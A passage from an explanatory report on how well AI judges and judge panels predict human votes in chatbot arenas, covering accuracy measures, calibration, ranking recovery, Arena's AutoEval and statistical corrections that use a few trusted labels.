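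Rewriting random clauses barely increased agreement among the judges. But on summaries, agreement with experts ended slightly higher after rewriting random clauses (0.516) than after rewriting the disputed ones (0.494). That difference is of borderline statistical significance.

This could happen with the tenant's emails. Suppose the guide asks for "a suitable tone", which some judges read as polite and others as firm. An editor could get the judges to agree by changing the phrase to "a polite tone", without asking the tenant which tone they prefer.

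Claude Opus 5.5 edited the clauses and was also one of the five judges, so the other judges may have ended up sharing its reading of a clause. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5.5 edited the random clauses too.

### Learning from preferences

*LLMAdBench*, which studies advertisements in chatbot replies, found low agreement among its AI judges. People compared versions of a reply that differed only in where the advertisement appeared. They answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall, for a total of 18,576 judgments. Eight leading models answered the same questions, and even the most stable ones changed their verdicts about a quarter of the time when the two versions swapped places.

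The models also favoured different positions than people did. After training on some of the human judgments, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, predicted people's answers better than any of the eight. People's preferences were therefore regular enough to learn, and the large models had missed some of the pattern.

The comparison favours the small model, which had examples of these people's choices to learn from. There were also only four positions, so it could have gained a lot by learning which ones people tend to like. Arena battles vary in far more ways. Still, the result shows that a few thousand relevant human judgments can be more useful than a much larger model.

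In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten AI judges each score replies on one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. They then trained a small model on preferences to predict from the ten scores how much someone would like a reply.

| Method | Variation in the target scores explained |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35.3% |
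| Average of the ten judges | 49.8% |
| Trained combination | 57.8% |

An AI model, not people, produced the target scores while playing one of 14 characters, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive. The experiment therefore shows that AI judges can predict an AI model's simulation of human preferences. If the judges and that model both rate long replies higher, this shared bias makes the panel's predictions look more accurate.

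Another of its results probably does carry over to people. The trained combination explained 69% to 70% of the variation when the target was the average of all 14 characters, which is easier to predict than a single character picked at random.

### The case for panels

A panel doesn't have to match every vote to be useful. If the aim is to find the reply that most people would prefer, the recorded vote is itself an unreliable label. Suppose voters split 70 to 30 on every battle. The vote then matches the majority's preference 70% of the time. A panel that picked the majority's reply 80% of the time would be a better guide, even though it would match only 62% of the votes:

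0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

That is close to what judges score on Arena-140k. But judges that are wrong 38% of the time on battles where all voters agree would also score 62%, and with only one vote per battle, we can't distinguish the two explanations.

The correlations in Mukherjee and colleagues, whose data include several human raters, can be used to estimate how well the average score of five AI judges would predict one person's score. Averaging multiplies a single judge's correlation with a person by the square root of the panel's effective size, which is calculated from the correlation between the judges' scores. The calculation assumes that the judges are interchangeable.

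| What they scored | One judge | Average of five judges | One other person | Average of five other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of language | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Hallucinations | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Task quality | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The panel is clearly better than one judge. It would predict a person's score better than another person would on task quality, about as well on hallucinations, and worse on language. Adding judges wouldn't fix the language result, because even an unlimited panel would reach only 0.35. Five people would do better than the panel on all three measures, but an arena battle has fewer than five voters.

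Panels also tend to be more consistent than single judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges kept their verdicts when two answers swapped places, and whether their preferences among six answers formed a coherent ranking. The best single judges were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult comparisons, and panels improved consistency by up to 15%. People were also inconsistent on up to a third of comparisons in complex tasks.

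In the same study, the more consistent judges tended to do better on two benchmarks with fixed labels. But consistency alone is a weak test, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would never change its verdict and would produce a perfectly coherent ranking.

Another advantage is that a panel's disagreement can help identify contested battles. Kohli's panel of nine was wrong about four times as often when it split as when it was unanimous. *JudgeProfile* provides some evidence that this extends to preferences, since its seven raters often disagreed on the disputed pairs and were unanimous on both controls. But AI judges can also split when people mostly agree. On a request for a home workout, the AI judges split 10 to 11, while the raters preferred the more specific reply by 6 to 1.

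Finally, an evaluator can rerun a panel at any time. Han and Kim collected 129,770 responses from their judges in about a day, and the evaluation cost $237. A panel of models with fixed versions can also apply the same standard to replies from 2024 and 2026, whereas arena voters may have become pickier between those years.

### What more judges can't supply

The benefits and limits of a panel are easier to see if we split a judge's score into parts:

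score = what people would favour + taste the judges share + the judge's own quirks + chance

Averaging reduces the last two, but the shared taste stays the same however many judges there are. This is one reason a panel's effective size has an upper limit.

A preference that all the AI judges share doesn't make them disagree, so detecting it requires labels from people. Showing the judges each pair of replies in both orders can remove much of a shared preference for one position. It doesn't reduce a shared preference for long replies, because changing the order doesn't change their length.

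Whether a preference shared by the judges is a bias depends on which people the panel is meant to represent. In *JudgeProfile*, always choosing the more verbose reply would match 79% of the labels in Nectar, which come from an AI model, but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, which has benchmark labels. A panel that favors detailed replies would therefore score well on Nectar and badly on PPE Best-of-K. Labels from the people it is meant to represent can correct the panel's average preference, as the new weights did to a small extent on Arena-140k.

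Such a correction still describes voters in general, while each arena vote comes from somebody with a particular purpose. One user in *JudgeProfile*'s arena data wrote, "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?" Reply A gave the correct sum but treated the 11 as a joke, and reply B explained the difference between adding two numbers and writing them side by side. Of the 21 judges, 19 found A funnier and 18 found B more rigorous, and they were surely right. But the better reply depends on whether the user was joking, and a larger panel would see only the same short message. The user voted for B, which may mean that the question was serious or that the user didn't find A's joke funny.

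## What accuracy can mean for a cheap judge

Researchers report at least five different quantities as the accuracy of a small, fast AI judge that replaces human voters. A judge that ranks first on one can rank lower on another.

| Measure | How to compute it | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with single votes | Share of battles in which the judge picks the voter's reply | How well the judge predicts the next voter |
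| Agreement with the human majority | Share in which it picks the reply most people prefer | How well it predicts a population's verdict |
| Agreement with a panel or costlier judge | Share in which it picks the same reply as that panel or judge | How well it can replace that panel or judge |
| Calibration and proper scores | Compare its stated probabilities with votes | How far to trust its probabilities |
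| Recovery of win rates or rankings | Compare models' scores from its verdicts with their scores from votes | Whether it leads to the same choice of model |

Arena-140k contains the votes needed for the first, fourth and fifth. The second requires several people to vote on each battle. The third requires no people, which is probably why it is so popular.

### Two judges and 100 battles

In a hypothetical set of 100 battles, 60 are one-sided, with 90% of people preferring the more popular reply, and 40 are close, with 55% preferring it. Judge X picks the more popular reply in 50 of the one-sided battles and all 40 close ones. Judge Y picks it in all 60 one-sided battles but only 20 of the close ones.

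X therefore agrees with the majority in 90 battles and Y in 80. For single votes, we weight each verdict by the share of people who would vote the same way:

X: 50 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.55 = 68

Y: 60 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.55 + 20 × 0.45 = 74

A judge that always picked the more popular reply would match 76 votes, which is the ceiling.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 90% | 80% |
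| Expected agreement with single votes | 68% | 74% |
| Agreement with a panel whose verdicts equal Y's | 70% | 100% |

X loses its lead on single votes because its mistakes are in one-sided battles, where picking the unpopular reply lowers the chance of matching the vote from 90% to 10%. Y's mistakes are in close battles, where the chance falls only from 55% to 45%. X's ten mistakes therefore lower its expected accuracy on single votes by eight points, while Y's twenty lower it by two. Agreement with the majority counts all thirty mistakes equally.

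For the last row, suppose the evaluator has no human labels and uses a panel whose consensus happens to match Y's verdict every time. X differs from the panel in 30 battles. X went against most people in 10 of them and the panel did in the other 20, so two thirds of X's apparent errors are the panel's. Y's perfect score is still the right figure for someone who only wants a cheaper replacement for the panel.

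### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A judge can also give a probability that its chosen reply will win the vote. The two error measures from the tests of panels apply here too. They are log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Both are proper scores, meaning that a judge gets the best expected result by stating the true vote share.

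| Judge and stated confidence in its choice | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Y, always 95% | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Any judge, always 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| X, always 68% | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Y, always 74% | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Y, 90% in one-sided battles and 50% in close ones | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| True vote share in every battle | 0.15 | 0.47 |

An overconfident Y does worse than X on both scores, even though it picks the voter's reply more often. Its log loss is also worse than that of a judge that always gives each reply a 50% chance, because each wrong prediction at 95% confidence has a loss of −ln 0.05, or about 3.

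The fifth row is more surprising. Y picks the less popular reply in half of the close battles, yet its scores match the best possible ones to two decimal places. In those battles it predicts 50% when the true figure is 55%. That error is small, but agreement with the majority depends only on picking the right side of 50%.

Calibration alone can't separate X at 68% from Y at 74%, since each judge's confidence equals its success rate. The proper scores can. They also make comparisons possible when nobody knows the ceiling, because the expected Brier score splits into two parts:

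E[(*q* − *p*)²] + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *q* is the stated probability that the first reply wins. The second part comes from disagreement among voters and is the same for every judge, so it cancels when we subtract one judge's score from another's on the same battles.

### What a score of 70% could mean

Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, tested judges on 6,858 Arena votes between pairs of websites that AI models had built. Letting an AI agent click through each site raised one judge's agreement with the votes from 65.6% to 69.1%. With a model trained on earlier votes, agreement rose from 68.2% to 70.2%. Each comparison used the same votes, so the gains are evidence that clicking through the sites helps, but it is much harder to say whether 70% agreement is good.

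The paper, several of whose authors work at Arena, describes each vote as the "ground truth user label", but each pair has only one vote. A judge with 70% accuracy has little room to improve if the highest achievable accuracy is 76%, but it misses about a quarter of the votes it could predict if that ceiling is 95%.

How ties are counted can change the accuracy figure just as much. Suppose a judge compares the two replies in each of 100 battles twice, with their order swapped the second time. In 80 battles it picks the same reply both times, and 60 of those picks match the human vote. In the other 20 it changes its pick.

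| Treatment of the 20 changed verdicts | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as ties, and ties as wrong | 60% |
| Average the two orders, as Chi and colleagues do | 70% |
| Leave them out | 75% |

Han and Kim used the first treatment when they measured judges' agreement with Arena-140k votes. Because they had dropped the tied votes, every tie from a judge (between 11.6% and 22.1% of its verdicts) counted as a disagreement. This partly explains why their Cohen's kappa values are only 0.05 to 0.30.

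The mix of battles matters too. In the website study, the filters removed near-identical pairs and kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes on the sites. Both steps probably raised the scores. Changing the mix in the X and Y example even changes the winner on single votes:

| One-sided and close battles | Judge X | Judge Y | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 74.5% | 86% | 86.5% |
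| 60 and 40 | 68% | 74% | 76% |
| 20 and 80 | 59.3% | 58% | 62% |

As the models in an arena become more evenly matched, the proportion of close battles should grow. Every judge's score would then fall, even if no judge had become worse.

Chance agreement also depends on how often each label occurs. In *ComplexIF* (2026), three judges checked whether replies from 14 models had followed particular instructions. Any two judges agreed on 94% to 96% of items. But about 90% of the judged items passed, so two judges would have agreed on roughly 85% by chance, and kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64. In an arena without ties, where the left and right replies win equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so a judge that matches 70% of the votes has a kappa of about 0.4.

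### Why a judge can miss single votes and still rank models

A ranking needs only the balance of verdicts to be right. Take model F again, which beats model G in 64% of their battles. Suppose a judge matches only 60% of the votes, and that its chance of a mistake is the same whichever model won. It will credit F with

0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 52.8%

of the wins. F's lead has shrunk to a fifth of its size, but F is still ahead. By Lee's formula, detecting such a small lead would take about 3,400 verdicts instead of 134 votes. A cheap judge can supply them if there are enough different prompts.

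This works only if the mistakes don't favour one of the models. Suppose F wrote the more popular reply in 36 of the 60 one-sided battles and 20 of the 40 close ones.

| Source | F's win rate |
|---|---|
| Votes, on average | 54.8% |
| Judge Y, with its mistakes spread evenly | 56% |
| Judge X, with its mistakes spread evenly | 54% |
| Judge X, with all ten mistakes against F | 46% |

In the last row, X still agrees with 90% of majorities and 68% of single votes, but it puts G ahead. Guerdan and colleagues call the difference between a judge's average and people's average the estimation bias. Here it is −8.8 points, and more verdicts with the same bias would only make the wrong order look more certain. An evaluator can correct the estimate with some human labels.

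Han and Kim's experiment includes both successes and failures. They ranked nine models by human votes and by each judge's verdicts on the same 4,000 battles. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's τ with the voters' ranking | Pairs in the wrong order, of 36 |
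|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that the median τ would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The rule that judges are bad at battles but good at rankings therefore held for only some judges, and an evaluator without votes couldn't have told which ones.

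The two small judges at the top did better than Anthropic's two larger ones. This suggests that the small judges' preferences are closer to arena voters', not that they are better at spotting mistakes. With only nine models, some of the gap may also be luck, since a judge whose disagreements fell at random could have produced any of these τ values.

When a cheap judge favours the same model as voters overall, it can need less data than a human poll. Of 23 pairs of models with a clear lead among voters, Haiku and Flash-Lite each settled on the voters' favourite in 22 with 25 verdicts per pair. Human votes needed samples of 50 or more for eight of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna did not settle on the voters' favourite for 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

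An evaluator's ranking correlation also depends on whose ranking it is compared with. Many automatic tests save money by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 anchors with the same judge. The resulting rankings had an average τ of 0.90 with that judge's ranking from all possible pairs, but only 0.48 with Arena's human ranking. High agreement with a ranking from the same judge therefore doesn't establish high agreement with human voters. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, since the judge saw 750 selected prompts and Arena's ranking covers everything its users ask.

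A very strong anchor leaves fewer informative prompts. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those verdicts can't show how the other models compare with one another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs 617 informative prompts to detect that one model does better than another on 55% of them. With o3 as the anchor, this means about 1,372 prompts in all, nearly twice as many as the test has.

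### AutoEval

Arena launched AutoEval on 30 July 2026 to give new models a provisional score before enough people have voted on them. It uses a reward model, which is an AI model that gives each reply a number. Arena trained this reward model on millions of past votes.

To score a new model, AutoEval takes real prompts that other models have already answered and has the new model answer them too. The reward model then scores both replies, and the difference becomes a fraction of a vote:

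new model's share of the vote = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>new</sub> − *r*<sub>other</sub>)</sup>)

If the new reply scores 0.5 higher, it gets 62% of the vote and the other reply gets 38%. These fractions go into Arena's usual ranking formula along with human votes on the other models. The result is ready in less than an hour, and Arena updates it once enough people have voted.

Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score every model released after that. The ranking by these scores had a correlation above 0.98 with the later ranking by live votes, and most of the scores fell well within the live scores' confidence intervals. The reward model's training data included no votes on those models, so these results are good evidence that AutoEval predicts the live leaderboard.

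We can learn little about single battles from the correlation. Arena claims that its reward model for text predicts votes "8–10% more accurately" than leading AI judges, but it doesn't give either accuracy. If one of those judges matched 65% of votes, the reward model could match anywhere from 70% to 75%, depending on whether the 8–10% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

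A correlation of 0.98 also doesn't mean that the top of the ranking is right. Arena doesn't name the type of correlation. If it is Spearman's, which depends on the squared differences between each model's two ranks, a ranking of 40 models could have its top eight in reverse order and still score 0.98. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on AI judges of search systems, warns that adding more systems of very different quality raises the correlation, even if the judge can't separate the best ones.

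Arena's second test deals with part of that objection. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when the live scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. These gaps are small, since a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of battles. But if the 90% figure includes the pairs more than 15 points apart, all the errors fall between 10 and 15 points. For example, if 100 pairs differed by more than 10 points and 80 of them by more than 15, AutoEval could be right on only half of the other 20 and still reach 90% overall. Below 5 points, the live votes can't reliably separate the models either.

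The test also doesn't show that AutoEval could rank a whole field of models without people, because the other models' scores rest on human votes. It covers only about three months, and Arena itself describes human preferences as "a moving target". The tested models came out before AutoEval did, so their developers had no published AutoEval score to aim for. Developers who learn what the reward model scores highly could improve their AutoEval results more than their results with voters.

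Even a perfect correlation would only mean that AutoEval reproduces the voters' ranking. If voters overlook wrong totals in friendly replies, a reward model trained on their votes will tend to reward those replies too, and correcting that tendency would lower the correlation.

### Comparing a judge with a person

A judge's score is easier to interpret next to a person's score on the same items. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test for deciding whether a judge can replace human annotators. It asks whether the judge represents a group of people better than one of its own members does. They recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items. Applied to battles, it works like this:

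1. Leave out one person. In each battle, find what share of the remaining people agree with the judge, and what share agree with the person left out.
2. Let *ρ*<sub>judge</sub> be the share of battles in which the judge does at least as well as that person, and *ρ*<sub>person</sub> the share in which the person does at least as well as the judge. A draw counts towards both.
3. Test whether *ρ*<sub>judge</sub> is significantly greater than *ρ*<sub>person</sub> − *ε*. The allowance *ε* reflects how much cheaper the judge is. They suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
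4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three readers vote A, A and B on the tenant's emails, and the judge picks A. When we leave out the third reader, the other two both agree with the judge rather than with that reader, so the judge wins. When we leave out the first reader, the other two are split, so the judge and the first reader draw.

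Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets a perfect *ρ*<sub>judge</sub> by always predicting the majority vote. We can therefore expect the test to favour X over Y, and with a large group of readers it does:

| | *ρ*<sub>judge</sub> | *ρ*<sub>person</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Judge Y | 0.89 | 0.85 |

With enough battles, both would pass without any allowance, because a randomly chosen reader agrees with the majority only 76% of the time. X wins by a larger margin because the test records who was closer to the group but not how much closer.

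In experiments with six models from 2024 or earlier, at least one judge passed on nine of ten datasets. The exception was a set of MT-Bench comparisons, the closest of the ten to arena battles. GPT-4o failed there even though it did at least as well as the left-out person on 77% of the comparisons. But each comparison had only about two annotators, so the "group" was usually one other person, which makes the failure weak evidence that the judge was worse than people.

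A judge can also pass the test because the human annotators were careless, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with one another. A judge is less likely to pass when annotators disagree because the task is a matter of taste, and following the majority then means ignoring the minority.

Arena-140k has only one vote per battle, which rules out the standard version. A version designed for cases with a single trusted expert could work. It recruits other people and tests whether they or the judge come closer to the expert's labels. In an arena, the person who wrote the prompt could serve as the expert on what they wanted. Chiang and colleagues had experts re-judge two sets of battles, which allows a rough comparison of this kind. In both sets, the GPT-4 judge agreed with the voters more often than one expert did and less often than the other.

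*Judge's Verdict* (2025) also compares 54 judges with people. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. Correlation is the easier requirement because it ignores a constant error. A judge that scored every answer one point too high would correlate perfectly with human scores, even though every score was wrong.

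### Consistency is not accuracy

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. Nine people had scored the same answers from 0 to 100. Tiwari measured the judges' consistency and their agreement with the people.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people's average score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 |
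| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 |

The more consistent judge had the lower correlation, and its scores were 23 points too high on average. Disagreement among people can't explain this, since the correlation between two people averaged 0.967. These judges are small and older, so the numbers don't apply to current ones.

Newer judges can also be more consistent without agreeing more closely with voters. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5 was the least affected by swapping the order of the replies. It gave consistent verdicts in 89.4% of battles, compared with 83.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Haiku agreed more closely with the voters.

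Inconsistency limits a judge's accuracy. If a judge picks different replies on two runs in 20% of battles, only one of the two picks in each of those battles can match the vote, so its average accuracy over the two runs can't exceed 90%. A consistency check can therefore reveal an unreliable judge, but it can't show that a judge is accurate, because a consistent judge may pick against the vote on both runs.

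### How far to trust a single verdict

All five measures are averages over many battles, so they don't show whether the judge is wrong about a particular one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* tries to estimate the risk that a panel's majority verdict on a given battle is wrong, without using any human labels.

Its method, SCUR, combines three warning signs. The first is how evenly the panel's preference is divided, after allowing for each judge's habits. The second is how uncertain individual judges are and how poorly their confidence fits a prediction from the other judges. The third is how much the verdicts change when the replies swap places or the instructions change. SCUR converts each sign into a percentile, *z*, by comparing the battle with others, and then calculates:

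risk = 1 − [(1 − *z*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *z*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *z*<sub>3</sub>)]<sup>1/3</sup>

A battle at the 90th, 50th and 20th percentiles has a risk of 1 − (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8)<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 0.66. The number is only for sorting battles, so it doesn't mean a 66% chance of error.

| Test, with a panel of 17 judges | Mismatches with the label, all items | Mismatches in the half with the lowest risk |
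|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| MMLU answer key | 23.0% | 6.2% |

The sorting clearly works, although a simpler score based on Dawid-Skene came close on arena votes, at 22.2%. The remaining 19.5% could be due to shared bias or unpredictable votes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* aims to catch panels that are confident and wrong, but all three signs could miss a shared preference for long replies.

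In a separate Arena analysis that Han and Kim cite, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026. Even when all twelve picked the same reply, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The models' unanimous choice is therefore a poor predictor of an individual voter's choice, though it may better predict what most people would choose.

Leaving out risky battles also changes what a score measures. If we kept only the one-sided battles, Y's agreement with single votes would rise from 74% to 90% without any improvement in Y. Evaluators should report how many battles they left out with the score. Asking one more person to vote on the omitted battles wouldn't resolve much, since in the close battles a new voter agrees with the majority only 55% of the time.

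### Which measure for which use

A company that trusts a costly judge and wants a cheaper one should measure agreement between the two on the kind of replies the cheaper judge will compare. The company still needs to check the cheaper judge against people's judgments occasionally, because it will inherit the costly one's faults.

Agreement with single votes is the natural measure for a judge that chooses which of two replies to show a user, since it estimates how often the user would have made the same choice. Y is better than X for this, while X is better for labelling a dataset with what most people prefer. To evaluate a judge for labelling, the evaluator needs several people to vote on each battle, and the alternative annotator test can help decide whether the judge is good enough to replace one of them.

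Proper scores are best when someone will act on how confident the judge is, such as by accepting verdicts with confidence above 90% and sending the rest to a person. If only that cutoff matters, the evaluator can measure how often the judge and people fall on the same side of it, as Guerdan and colleagues do for filtering harmful content.

A team choosing between models should look at win rates, and especially at whether the judge's mistakes favour one model. When LMSYS (2024) introduced ArenaHard, it asked for a test that agrees with people and also separates models with high confidence. Both are necessary, but even a biased judge can easily separate models with high confidence if it gives thousands of verdicts. The most useful check tests the judge on models as closely matched as the ones the team is choosing between.

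None of the five measures can show which reply is factually right unless the label comes from an answer key or a competent fact-check. For example, a judge of the restaurant bill should be scored against the correct answer, €23.76, no matter how many people liked the other reply. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard based on factual accuracy as well as votes.

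## Correcting a cheap judge with a few trusted labels

Once an evaluator has decided what a judge should match, a small set of trusted labels can correct much of the judge's systematic error. These labels can come from voters, experts, a stronger model or a panel of judges. The evaluator runs the judge on every battle, gets trusted labels for some of them, and uses the differences between the judge's verdicts and those labels to adjust the judge's results. This works best for averages such as a model's win rate, and usually can't identify which individual verdicts are wrong.

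### Two ways to correct a win rate

Suppose a judge prefers a model's reply in 60% of its battles. The judge agrees with 75% of the trusted labels that favour the model (its sensitivity) and 65% of those that favour the opponent (its specificity). The judge therefore credits the model with 35% of the battles the model lost.

The judge's observed rate combines the wins it recognises with the losses it counts as wins:

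observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The judge's sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1. At exactly 1, the verdicts carry no information about the labels and the formula divides by zero.

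The alternative is to measure the average gap between the trusted labels and the judge, then add it to the judge's overall result. Suppose that in 200 battles with trusted labels, the model wins 125 according to the labels and 120 according to the judge. The gap is 5/200, or 2.5 percentage points, and adding it to the judge's overall 60% again gives 62.5%. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels.

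The first correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled battles as in the rest. The second assumes that the average gap between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels is the same. Both assumptions hold, apart from sampling error, if the evaluator picks the labelled battles at random from the full set. But evaluators often reuse old labels, and then either assumption may fail.

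Suppose the old labels come from battles in which the model won 40% of the time. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would have put the model's win rate at 51%, a gap of −11 points. Adding that gap to the new 60% gives 49%, which is far too low, while the error-rate formula still gives 62.5%.

The error-rate formula fails when the judge's behaviour changes. If a new version of the model writes longer replies, and the judge's bias towards length lowers its specificity to 0.55, the measured win rate will be about 64%. Correcting that with the old specificity gives 72%, although the true rate is still 62.5%.

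### Arena votes as the trusted labels

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested the error-rate correction on Arena votes for six models from 2023, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Each of 100 trials used a random tenth of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the other nine tenths to test the result.

GPT-4.1 mini's uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the win rate among voters in 95% to 99% of trials, as they should. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, while some of the models were only about six points apart. Tests with other judges show what that imprecision can do to a ranking:

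| Judge | Share of votes used as trusted labels | Trials with the exact ranking, uncorrected | Trials with the exact ranking, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 ranked the models almost perfectly without correction. With few labels, the correction removed a harmless bias but added enough noise to put models in the wrong order.

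The paper assumes that people don't disagree, or that some rule has settled their disagreements. Estimating a win rate doesn't require this assumption, because single votes are enough to measure an average. But the assumption affects how we should read the judge's error rates, because when voters are divided, some of the "errors" just reflect minority votes.

### How many labels a judge can save

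An evaluator with 100 trusted labels could simply report their average and ignore the judge. In the first example, where the true win rate is 62.5%, the judge is surprisingly little help even if its verdicts are free and unlimited:

| Method, with 100 randomly chosen trusted labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | ±9.5 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±22 points |
| Adding the average gap | ±10.5 points |
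| Adding a weighted gap | ±8.7 points |

The error-rate correction does worst because it divides by 0.40, which multiplies any error in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. The last method reduces the judge's influence with a weight *w*:

label average + *w* × (judge's rate on all battles − judge's rate on the labelled battles)

A weight of 1 adds the full gap, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.39.

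With the best weight, the share of labels that the judge saves is *r*², where *r* is the correlation between its verdicts and the labels. In the example *r* is about 0.4, so 84 labels with the judge are as good as 100 without it. If each model wins half the time and the judge is equally accurate whichever wins, *r* is twice its accuracy minus 1. The best judge on Arena-140k in *JudgeProfile* matched 67% of votes, which would save about 12% of the labels. A judge would need to match 85% to save half, and the error-rate correction needs that same accuracy to do as well as the labels alone.

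*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* checked seven judges against this kind of threshold, using Arena battles that involved Alpaca-13B, an older model. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with human preference labels, GPT-4.1 mini did pass when it judged GPT-4's replies, so a judge's usefulness also depends on the task.

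Disagreement among voters limits how many votes even an ideal judge can save. If voters split 70 to 30 on every battle and each model wins the majority in half of them, a judge that knew every vote share exactly would reduce the number of votes needed by only 16%. This is because the evaluator has to check the judge against noisy votes.

Dorner and co-authors proved that when a task has correct answers and the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

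For example, suppose a model and a judge each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The judge marks the model's answer as right whenever it matches its own. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong, so the judge's mark can't be used to tell which one made the mistake. The correlation between the judge's marks and the truth is about 0.62, which saves 39% of the labels. As both become more accurate, the saving approaches but never exceeds 50%.

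This is a problem for evaluating the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. The limit doesn't apply to a judge that is more accurate than the model. The number of labels needed also depends on the precision required, so an evaluator who needs only a rough ranking may need far fewer.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

The savings can be much larger if one correction works for several models. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrate a judge on replies from one policy (their term for a model and its settings), apply that calibration to other policies, and use a few more labels to check whether it still holds.

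Their method has four steps:

1. The cheap judge scores every reply from every policy.
2. A trusted scorer also scores a sample of replies. A fitted curve then converts each cheap score into the trusted score it usually corresponds to. A higher cheap score never converts to a lower trusted one. The curve can also take the length of the reply into account.
3. The average converted score becomes the policy's estimated quality, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the curve.
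4. For each new policy, a small audit tests whether the average gap between trusted and converted scores is zero.

The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies. The first was Llama 3.3 70B, the second was the same model with a different random seed, and the third was the same model with different instructions. The fourth used the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the fifth gave deliberately confusing and unhelpful replies.

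The trusted labels came from GPT-5, not from people; it scored every reply from 0 to 100. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much. The experiment used prompts from Arena but not the votes, so it shows how well a cheap model can recover GPT-5's average scores rather than people's preferences.

By this standard, the method worked well. The confidence intervals from uncorrected scores never contained GPT-5's average, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The typical error fell by 72%. With trusted labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ranked 99% of policy pairs in the same order as GPT-5. Across all sample sizes and shares of trusted labels, it did so for 94% of pairs on average.

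The ranking improved less than these figures suggest, because the uncorrected judge already ordered 91% of pairs correctly. Most of the policies also differed in obvious ways. The exception is the pair that differed only by random seed, so neither policy is really better and the "correct" order is a matter of chance. A company comparing two similar versions of its chatbot would have a harder task.

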